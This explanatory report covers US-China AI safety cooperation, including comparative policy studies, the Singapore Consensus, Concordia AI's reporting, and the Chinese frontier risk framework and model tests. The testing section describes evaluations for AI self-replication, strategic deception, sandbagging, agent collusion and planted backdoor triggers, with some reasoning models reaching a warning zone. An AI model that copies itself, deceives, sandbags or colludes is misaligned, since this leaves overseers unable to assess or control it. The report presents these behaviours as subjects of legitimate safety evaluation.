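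In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most of them from 2023 or later. They took the government documents from a database called Digital Policy Alert and from Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China, and added company white papers and technical reports. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each side tells its own public. They read the texts line by line and tagged 430 passages by risk or governance method, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University research centre. Two authors separately rated the overlap on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" that there were also key differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

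| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure under unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
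| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are on goals that any government can support without giving up much, such as reliable systems and wide consultation. The overlap is weaker on liability, meaning who pays when something goes wrong (bottom row).

The American half of the comparison is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded before the paper came out. The sample also includes 13 company documents from China but only three from the United States. The researchers did not calculate how often their coders agreed, and policy documents can't show how officials enforce a rule. Siddiqui and colleagues add that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where governments already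 agree; two governments may have more need to discuss their differences.

### What an evaluation can prove

Evaluation was one of the areas of moderate overlap. Documents from both countries called for tests before and after release, and for standard ways of running them, but the tests differed. Those in Biden's order were meant to measure whether AI makes it easier to build a weapon than it would be without AI. The nearest Chinese equivalent that Siddiqui and colleagues found was a CAICT benchmark that classed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass that kind of test by refusing to answer and still do badly on the American kind.

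The documents also differed on who should do the testing. American companies had promised independent evaluation as something good in itself, while an Alibaba white paper presented a neutral third party as an option for firms that could not do their own testing. This was the position in early 2024, when the researchers already saw the two sides converging.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), much would remain unsettled even if both sides used an identical test. It is only marginally a joint text, since Brian Tse of Concordia AI is the only one of its 29 authors at a Chinese organisation and, according to a note, authorship does not necessarily mean endorsement of every part. The paper compares AI companies' practice with established risk management standards, stage by stage, and sorts the problems into three types: experts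 disagree about the answer, AI practice conflicts with the established methods, or people know what to do but don't do it properly.

Their most basic point is that a capability test measures what a model can do, while risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. To estimate risk from test scores, someone has to work out who would misuse the model, which steps of an attack it would make easier, and what defences the attacker would face. There is little guidance on how to use test scores in such an estimate.

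Small changes in a prompt's wording can also shift the scores, and weak elicitation can hide abilities that later users will bring out. Outside testers who see only a model's answers miss risks that deeper access would reveal, but deeper access exposes the developer's secrets. The testers have secrets of their own to protect, and Ziosi and colleagues describe this problem of "mutual privacy" as largely unexplored. Many supposedly external audits have also depended on the developer, who picks and pays the auditor and may be able to block a bad result.

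When tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, some companies treat this as a reason to stop development or withhold the release, while others add safeguards and carry on. Many companies also leave out a safety margin for abilities that the tests failed to reveal. Ziosi and colleagues class the inconsistency between companies as a failure of implementation, and they class the question of how much access testers need as a lack of consensus. They list who should work on each problem but deliberately propose no solutions.

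### What rivals can safely share

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting that Singapore's government hosted itself on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 people from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, prepared a draft from existing research agendas, and the organisers revised it after several rounds of comments. The intermediaries attended as guests: Tse and Kwan Yee Ng from Concordia AI, and Fynn Heide and Saad Siddiqui from the Safe AI Forum.

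The guest list was broader than at the International Dialogues. It included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, and a researcher from BAAI, which the US government had put on its Entity List a month earlier. All of them contributed as individuals.

The document divides technical safety research into three areas:

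- Risk assessment covers ways to measure harm and its likelihood. One example is the "uplift study", which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system. Another is a secure testing facility where the tester can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see the test.
- Development covers ways to specify how a system should behave, build it accordingly and check the result.
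- Control covers what happens after release, such as monitoring, off-switches and tools for tracing AI-generated content.

Some of this work counts as an "area of mutual interest", meaning research or information that a developer would gain from sharing widely, even with competitors. The idea is modeled on aviation, where Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information. Examples in AI include risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, lessons about which risk management practices fail, and warnings that a new system could help criminals anywhere. But methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share, so a country might tell its rival that a model is dangerous without explaining how it got the model to show this.

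The Singapore document's idea of mutual interest came partly from the Safe AI Forum. The document cites *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) when it discusses the idea. That paper's 22 authors, all at Western institutions, include two of the forum's staff. Its test is stricter than the Singapore document's because it starts from the risks of cooperation. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or let someone plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

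By that standard, Bucknall and colleagues found that methods for verifying claims about AI systems and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, were easier areas than the rest. They judged evaluations and shared infrastructure harder, though not off limits. The Singapore document cites them but lists "risk evaluations" with verification and standards as promising areas without ranking them by difficulty, so on its own it gives too optimistic a view of joint testing.

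Concordia AI had a much larger role in the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a meeting in May 2026. Tse sat on the steering committee, his colleague Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers, and two more Concordia employees worked in the secretariat. The contributors included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas the 2025 edition listed nobody from a Chinese technology company.

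The new edition adds a fourth research area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also says that evaluation reports should include the system version, test environment, task, elicitation procedure, success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

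### Shared analysis or careful omission

Of the four groups, Clymer and colleagues give the most precise recommendations for action, saying what a developer should do and by what point. The Singapore contributors mostly name fields of research, although a tester could immediately adopt their 2026 list for evaluation reports. Ziosi and colleagues pose precise questions for others to answer. Siddiqui and colleagues counted carefully, but a category as wide as "reliability" can hide a lot of disagreement.

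Agreement on the Singapore Consensus depended heavily on leaving things out. Both editions exclude research on AI policy, and the drafting process was meant to collect points of broad consensus. The 2025 edition does describe one large dispute, over whether humans will lose control of AI within several years. It reports that some experts find this implausible and others likely, then discusses how to study the risk. That is reasonable, because people can agree to measure a danger without agreeing on its size, but nobody had to give up a position to sign.

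Clymer and colleagues did more of the analysis together. They tied each safeguard to a specific danger, so a critic can challenge a particular step in the reasoning. They also addressed whether powerful AI should spread widely, a question that divides the AI industry. They grant that its spread can strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating, but conclude that developers should be cautious once AI can rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels.

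The paper proposes no obligations between the two countries. Developers would report to their own governments, and neither government would have to tell the other anything or let it check. Both sides can easily accept even the demand for protection against well-resourced thieves, since each can see the other as a potential thief.

The texts are also less independent than their long author lists suggest. Siddiqui worked on the safeguards paper, the document comparison, the study of cooperation between rivals and the first Singapore edition. Sören Mindermann co-wrote the safeguards paper and was a lead writer of the second Singapore edition. That edition calls for ways to tell outside authorities about powerful AI systems that companies use internally, which is close to the third safeguard from the Safe AI Forum's workshop. The idea may have passed from that 20-person workshop to a document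 with a government host, so the similarity is weak evidence that two separate groups reached the same view. The second Singapore edition still lists "clear, operationalizable red lines" as a research priority, more than two years after the Beijing signatories asked for them.

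## Concordia AI's reporting, translation and meetings

Concordia AI is based in Beijing, with a second office in Singapore, whereas the Safe AI Forum deals with China from outside. Much of what Concordia publishes explains Chinese research and policy to foreigners. It also introduces Western ideas to China, though that work is less visible.

### Founder, staff and aims

Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder and chief executive, described his career in *Chinese AI*, a 2025 episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He started in AI about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University and a deep learning hardware company. He then moved to Britain and became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum also worked. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the release of early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he helped BAAI draft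 ethical principles for AI. He founded Concordia AI at about that time, so in 2019 or soon after. Before he turned to AI safety, he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's 2025 profile, *Brian Tse*.

Tse calls Concordia AI an "independent social enterprise", a term for a business or similar body with a social purpose. It isn't a legal form in Chinese company law, so it doesn't specify who owns the organisation or whom it answers to. Concordia AI's stated mission is to advance AI safety and governance worldwide. Tse divides its work into three parts: staff sit on national standards committees and advise government bodies; they help AI companies and laboratories write safety frameworks; and they organise meetings and publish research for readers abroad.

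The podcast's host suggested FAR.AI, the nonprofit that incubated the Safe AI Forum, as the nearest American equivalent. Tse agreed that the two had a lot in common but pointed to Concordia AI's role in national policy and standards. That role gives Concordia AI knowledge that a foreign observer would struggle to get, but it also means that the organization sometimes reports on institutions it advises. Concordia AI's 2025 event notice *AI Governance in Singapore* lists Tse as an adviser to the World AI Conference and an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance. The newsletter covers the conference every summer. The alliance, according to ChinAI, helps CAICT recruit companies for its model tests.

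Kwan Yee Ng runs Concordia AI's international work. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Kwan Yee Ng*, Ng studied international relations at the London School of Economics, took a master's degree at Peking University, and worked there with Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of US-China relations. Ng was also a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. At Concordia AI, Ng has managed dealings with the United Nations, the AI summits and track 2 dialogues.

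Thirty countries, the UN and the European Union supported the international AI safety report that Ng helped write, and 75 experts oversaw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Ng again, along with Scott Singer, co-author of the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, so the team included at least two people who follow Chinese AI safety professionally.

### The newsletter

Concordia AI publishes *AI Safety in China* in English on the publishing platform Substack. It began as a monthly digest that sometimes ran late. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered January to March in one long issue because the staff had been busy with the Paris summit and other research. By autumn 2026, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad were producing a brief roughly every two weeks, with longer analyses in between.

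A typical item gives the background to an event and then its implications. Early in 2026, for instance, the standards committee TC260 created a working group for AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* took this as a sign that safety was becoming a higher priority for the committee and that national standards could come sooner. It said the next thing to watch was whether and when the group would update the committee's plan for AI safety standards.

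Concordia AI also covers rules that rarely make the news abroad. Its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a final regulation on companion chatbots. Regulators softened several of the draft's requirements but strengthened child protection, requiring parental consent for children under 14 and banning virtual romantic partners for all minors. The same issue covers a standards body's 90-page report, which describes 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards. It also covers a draft AI law by scholars at Nanjing University, the third such draft from legal academics.

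Concordia AI wants China and the West to cooperate, but its newsletter also reports discouraging news. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank had also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The issue noted that China's arms control white paper discussed AI in connection with dual-use chemicals, but not other weapons risks or cyber risks from AI.

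Anyone who follows Chinese AI policy only through a newsletter about safety may overestimate how much of that policy is about safety, and forget how much is about growth, chips and control of information.

### Counting Chinese safety research

Concordia AI published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, where Tse gave copies to other attendees. Staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. New editions followed in May 2024, in 2025 and in July 2026.

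The Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* is a 107-slide deck on research, policy, diplomacy, companies, expert views and public opinion. For the research chapter, Concordia AI's staff collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. They kept only work on large models or on AI for science, and accepted that this would exclude many relevant papers on smaller models. They sorted the papers by subject, such as alignment (making a system pursue the aims its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it).

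Concordia AI identified the key groups behind this work from the last two or three names on each paper, since senior researchers usually come last. A group counted as key if one of its members was among those names on at least three papers, a stricter rule than the one used in 2023. Concordia AI dropped five groups, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, so the total fell from 13 to 11 even though more papers were coming out.

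| | Spring 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on frontier AI safety | Nearly 15 a month, averaged over six months | 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025 |
| Key research groups | 11 | 28, of which 20 at universities |

The 2026 numbers come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which also reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. The figures imply that monthly output almost quadrupled in two years. The real growth is probably large but hard to state precisely, because the early figure is an average and the later one covers a single month, which may be unrepresentative since AI papers cluster around conference deadlines.

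The number of groups is a worse guide to growth. Tse put it at around 31 in the 2025 edition, and it fell slightly by 2026 while output rose. The 2024 edition showed that a change in the counting rule can lower the count by itself. EconoTimes also points out that these figures measure published research, not funding or the number of full-time safety jobs.

Concordia AI also tried to judge quality. In 2024, eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety author who had received a best-paper award or nomination from a top conference, or who appeared on a Stanford list of the most-cited scientists. The staff admitted that these measures were incomplete and out of date. The measures also count achievements in any area of AI, so a well-known computer vision researcher with three mediocre safety papers would meet them.

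A team at Tianjin University built tests for power-seeking and "self-awareness" in language models. Researchers from Peking University and WeChat planted hidden triggers in AI shopping agents and found that the attack often worked. Western safety researchers were working on the same topics at the time, so these examples support the report's claim of overlap better than the totals do. Work on interpretability was much rarer.

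Tse and Ng have used the reports to make a political argument. Tse's *Time* article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, argues against the idea that America can neglect safety because China does. Ng presented one edition to a Western audience in *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by FAR.AI that sorted Chinese measures from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The two appeared together on *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Carnegie Council podcast whose introduction calls Chinese AI safety "much more advanced" than people generally appreciate.

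The argument reaches people who have few other sources. The Cognitive Revolution's host said that technical staff at American AI companies often assume that China will never slow down or doesn't care about safety. After talking to Tse, the host, who acknowledged that he had never been to China, concluded that the evidence suggested a very different picture. Tse cited a survey in which around 80% of Chinese students expected AI to do more good than harm, but he described the available polling as limited.

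### What *anquan* means

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both AI safety and AI security, which are separate fields in English. Concordia AI's 2024 report defines safety as protection against broad harm that AI systems could cause, through accidents or misuse, and security as the protection of AI systems from attack. Under these definitions, it is a security failure if a thief copies a model's trained parameters and a safety failure if the model helps someone make nerve gas.

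The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and readers will understand the two differently. A hypothetical Chinese regulation might require providers to "conduct an *anquan* assessment before releasing a large model." If the translator writes "safety assessment", an American AI researcher will think of tests for help with bioweapons or for deceptive behaviour. "Security assessment" suggests hackers and leaked data. A compliance officer at a Chinese company may think first of whether the chatbot will say anything politically forbidden. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, says that *anquan* in Chinese AI debates has more often meant public safety and social stability than loss of control.

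To judge whether "safety assessment" is an accurate translation, a translator has to look beyond the sentence to the tests the regulation lists, the agency that issued it and the earlier rules it cites. If the annex contains 2,000 questions about banned political content, "safety assessment" is misleading even though it is a valid dictionary translation.

Where the meaning remains unclear, Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security". In *ChinAI #343*, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University uses the same double term to translate the title of a CAICT report. The term is accurate, but it leaves readers to work out which meaning is intended, and headlines tend to shorten it. Ding's headline on CAICT's 2026 tests, for example, has only "safety", although the text below it has both words.

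Chinese institutions also choose how to translate *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", when they pick an English name. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, CnAISDA's Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network", which leaves open which meaning is intended. The English name uses "Safety" and puts it before "Development", so a foreign official who sees it will naturally think of the British and American safety institutes.

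The ambiguity of *anquan* affects judgements about what China would agree to. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke about keeping AI *anquan*, and a prominent safety researcher joked to Triolo's group that the remarks "could have been written by me". Triolo concluded that the Chinese debate was widening to include the catastrophic risks that worry Western researchers. But Alvin Graylin, who attended the same conference, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He therefore expected proposals about runaway AI to fail and thought joint work against criminals and terrorists was more likely to succeed.

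Both may be right, since a leader's speech can point to a change that officials have not yet made. But Graylin's reading gained support two months later. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including the threat to the country's political regime. An English summary that called the essay a warning about "AI safety" would be a defensible translation, but it would mislead most Western readers.

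Concordia AI's statistics depend on how it interprets *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Its 2024 count excluded research on autonomous weapons and on protecting model weights, data and buildings, but included topics that belong to both fields, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks. Its staff also found that several Chinese industry associations had set up *anquan* committees that dealt mainly with content and data security. If they had counted everything with *anquan* in the title, China would have looked far more concerned about extreme risks than it was.

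Newer terms cause similar problems. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in a *zhineng baofa*. This can be translated as "intelligence explosion", the English term for AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate. But some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. "Intelligence explosion" makes the journal sound closer to Westerners who worry about AI than its editors may have intended, although the warning about survival is clear in either translation.

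### Western work in Chinese

Less of Concordia AI's work in the other direction is public, because much of it happens in committees and private consultations. Tse says his staff give expert advice to Chinese government bodies and help companies adopt safety practices. The main published result, the risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, resembles the policies of Western developers. Tse has also co-edited *Global Perspective on AI Governance* for Tongji University Press in Shanghai.

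Concordia AI reported that it was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the Seoul summit in May 2024. Tse spoke in the ministers' session, where the institutes presented their testing work and delegates discussed cooperation on safety tests and the interim version of the international report that Ng had worked on. China did not join the network of institutes that came out of the summit, so Tse was useful as someone who had seen the presentations and could explain them in Chinese.

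Tse says that technology and policy circles in China are closely connected, unlike Silicon Valley and Washington. If so, an argument that persuades a researcher on a standards committee may soon reach the officials who run it. This is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders can't see what Concordia AI tells a ministry or whether the ministry listens. The newsletter is easier to check, since anyone who reads Chinese can compare it with its sources.

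The Singapore office reaches a third audience. In July 2025 it published *State of AI Safety in Singapore*, co-written by Jonathan Lee, who had worked on foreign affairs and defence for the Singaporean government. An official from the founding team of Singapore's AI safety institute joined Tse on a panel about the report. Singapore belongs to the network of institutes and has tested models with BAAI, so Concordia AI's contacts there include people who work with both sides.

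### Forums at the World AI Conference

Concordia AI's most public work inside China is its forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which it held each year from 2024 to 2026. The central government backs the conference. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2025, and Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time in 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes that year's conference as a crucial place for Beijing to promote its model of global AI development.

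The forum on 5 July 2024 covered safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation, according to Concordia AI. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Three other speakers, Zeng Yi, Ruimin He and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, were members of the UN's advisory body on AI. One theme was the weakness of current safety methods.

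In July 2026 Concordia AI called the event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, a name that reflects the spread of AI agents. Bengio and Zhou returned. The other leading speakers were Xue Lan of Tsinghua; Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser; and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology. They discussed open-weight models, AI that improves itself, and global governance.

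Open weights were a sensitive choice. Three months earlier, Bengio had signed the London statement, which called for delaying some open-weight releases. Xi's keynote, by contrast, put openness at the centre of China's AI strategy. The heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin during the conference that they felt no government pressure to close their models. Yet Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported the same month that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models.

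Graylin thought the companies might not have been told, officials might disagree among themselves, or the planned limits might be narrow. By late October China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI told its readers were "not the end of open weight". That best fits the possibility that the limits were narrow. In September, after the forum, Concordia AI's staff had also published an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open models.

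Self-improving AI was the first red line in the 2024 Beijing statement, but by 2026 it was part of companies' business plans. Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the statement, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reported in November, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Graylin had found in July that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance and gave little priority to loss of control. A public session on the subject in Shanghai, with Bengio and the head of a state-backed laboratory on the programme, therefore addressed a gap.

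How much such a session can change is uncertain. Speakers at a forum don't have to agree on a text, so a forum provides weaker evidence of consensus than an IDAIS statement. The conference gives Concordia AI an audience of Chinese officials and executives that it could hardly assemble alone, but it also gives the Chinese government well-known foreign scientists at its showcase. The exchange is probably worthwhile for Bengio, who wants Chinese developers to hear his warnings.

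### The autumn 2026 visit to the United States

In the autumn of 2026, Tse and Ng took the same work to the United States. The fullest account is *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), an article on the news site SFist that summarises another outlet's reporting. In October, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Tse had advised OpenAI seven years earlier.

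The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, spoke at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, and attended events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment, so it is unclear whether it had any contact with the group.

According to Tse and Ng, the talks covered Chinese AI research, worries about safety, and a possible international effort to slow the development of ever more powerful systems. Ng said that American researchers mainly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

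The question about a slowdown followed calls in September by several American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, for slower development at the frontier. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and President Trump called efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China. Before meeting Xi later that month, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Neither side agreed to a slowdown at the meeting.

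Beijing had publicly said no, and Concordia AI had no authority to give a different answer, but its staff could usefully explain how firm the refusal was. A foreign ministry that rejects an American proposal in the month of a summit may object to who proposed it, to the timing, or to the whole idea. The official statements don't make clear which. People who talk regularly to Chinese advisers and laboratories may have a better guess, though they can't be certain.

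Concordia AI could say much more about how seriously Chinese developers take the risks. It could point to 28 research groups and a growing number of papers, but also to laboratories that treat safety as a formality. An honest briefing would have included both, and the newsletter's record suggests that Concordia AI's staff are willing to give one.

The visit came at an awkward time. By mid-November the United States and nine allies had signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China, and the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Two Republican members of Congress, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were reportedly investigating that use. These developments give American companies more reason to be careful about whom they host, though none of them forbids a briefing on safety research.

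## Concordia AI's risk framework and model testing

Besides its reporting, Concordia AI does technical work on how to test AI models and use the results. It wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They published it in July 2025 and revised it a year later. Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives Chinese and foreign models the same tests. Both projects draw heavily on Western methods and are the clearest example of evaluation practice spreading from the West to China.

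### From a test result to a decision

The framework covers four kinds of risk: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks such as collusion among AI agents. A high score on a test does not make a model dangerous by itself, so developers who follow the framework look at three things together. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define them in a companion document for open-weight models:

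- The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, the rules that apply and the available oversight.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, from a criminal to the model's own misaligned goals.
- The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible.

Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations (the capability), a criminal gang wants to extort money from an electricity company (the threat source), and anyone with a credit card can use the model (the environment). If the developer restricts access to vetted security firms, the model's capability stays the same, but the risk falls because the gang can't easily get access.

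The framework has red lines too, but they differ from those in the Beijing statement. The Beijing signatories drew theirs around capabilities and behaviours. Here a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning. According to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the technical report that applied the framework to real models, yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to a red-line outcome. The lines divide models into three zones, each with its own decision:

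| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploys the model as usual and keeps monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthens the safeguards and controls who can use the model |
| Red | Suspends development or deployment until the risk is low enough |

The 2026 revision, Framework 2.0, has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, assigning it to a zone, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process. A developer with a yellow-zone model can check users' identities, filter requests and answers, and oversee where customers deploy the model. The developer then reassesses the model and repeats these steps until the remaining risk is acceptable.

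Evaluators use judgement to assign a model to a zone after the analysis. No formula turns, say, 60% on a hacking test into "yellow", and Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" over a separate test for each factor. That is sensible, since the same score can indicate different levels of risk in different settings. But two honest evaluators could put the same model in different zones, and a developer who wants to release a model has some room to argue for a lower-risk zone.

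### What came from Western companies

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company policies of this kind in late 2023. By March 2025, METR (2025), an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had identified several elements that such policies shared, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights against theft, limits on how users can reach dangerous capabilities, and conditions for halting deployment. Three of these four have close counterparts in the Chinese framework. The yellow lines largely serve as capability thresholds, the yellow zone includes limits on access, and the red zone calls for halting deployment. Protection against theft also matters, but only while a developer keeps the weights private.

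The analysis of environment, threat and capability also resembles Western work. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum a month before the Chinese framework, treats mapping the pathways from a model to a severe outcome as central to identifying risks. The Chinese framework's stages resemble the four in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal from the nonprofit SaferAI: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. This resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing, because SaferAI took its structure from risk management in other industries, and Tse and colleagues, who cite the international standard on risk assessment directly, could have done the same.

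The Shanghai laboratory contributed a principle it calls the "AI-45° Law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of the two would follow a 45-degree line. The principle guides the laboratory's choice of what to study, but it doesn't specify where a developer should set a yellow line.

Concordia AI's framework drew on Western safety policies of mixed quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers and found their commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would have scored 54%, three times the median. The zones in the Chinese framework make the intended response clearer, but outsiders can find it just as hard to check whether a model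 belongs in a particular zone.

### The laboratory's tests of 18 models

The technical report was published in the same month as the framework under the laboratory's name, though AI Frontiers also credits Concordia AI. The researchers tested 18 models, 13 of them with open weights, from seven developers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. They ran most of the general ability tests on OpenCompass, a Chinese open-source platform, and used the British institute's Inspect software for tests in which a model must use tools or work through many steps.

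The risk tests covered seven areas. In the cyber tests, for instance, a model had to break into a server and find hidden text (a "capture-the-flag" exercise), or analyse a weakness and write a working attack. In biology, it had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The self-replication test measured whether an AI agent could copy its own weights, code and software environment onto other machines and get the copy running without human supervision. The researchers also looked for "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

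| Area | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
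| Collusion | No zone assigned |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, account for the yellow results on self-replication and deception. No model reached a red zone, but safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually worsened in newer models.

For biological and chemical risks, the researchers had scores for models' hazardous knowledge and for how often the models refused to share it, but wrote that they would need detailed threat modelling before they could say more. They did not assign collusion a zone because the risk depends on how many agents interact, so it can't be determined from one model's capability.

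The finding that no model crossed a red line doesn't cover the strongest systems of mid-2025, because several of the American models tested were their developers' smaller or cheaper ones, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may partly explain a difference from the British results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models began to complete expert-level cyber tasks that usually require ten years' experience. Both findings can be true, since a model can solve some expert tasks and still fall short of the laboratory's yellow line, but a "green" rating sounds safer than the British finding.

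Second, scores depended heavily on the model's settings. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b scored 76.7 on a mathematics competition with its reasoning mode on and 33.3 with it off. On GAIA, a test of everyday tasks that require tools, it did better without reasoning, scoring 33.9 compared with 26.1. These tests measure general ability, but the same can happen in tests of dangerous abilities, so an evaluator who tries only one mode may miss what the model can do.

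Shanghai AI Lab updated the work in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. The researchers added more complex cyber scenarios, tested how well newly released models could persuade other models, and studied how agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. They also tested countermeasures, which the first edition did not include, so developers whose models fall in the yellow zone now have measures they can try.

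### When the developer publishes the weights

Most of the yellow-zone measures depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model. A developer that has published the weights can't check identities, filter requests or withdraw the model, and many of the Chinese models that the framework might apply to are open-weight. Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) addressed this gap in November 2026 with the companion document by Tse and colleagues.

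Their main change is to lower the thresholds. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can assess it as customers will use it, with safeguards in place, but one that publishes the weights has to assess what a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the model do with further training. One capable team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model online for ordinary users to download. An ability that is acceptable in a closed model may therefore be unacceptable in an open one.

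Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, societal resilience, or a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses a threshold when its environment, threat sources and capabilities could together cause more harm than society can absorb. If suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, for example, a model with some dangerous biological knowledge poses less risk. Tse and colleagues don't resolve a problem this creates for open-weight models. People everywhere can download them, so a threshold suited to a well-defended country may be too high for a poorly defended one.

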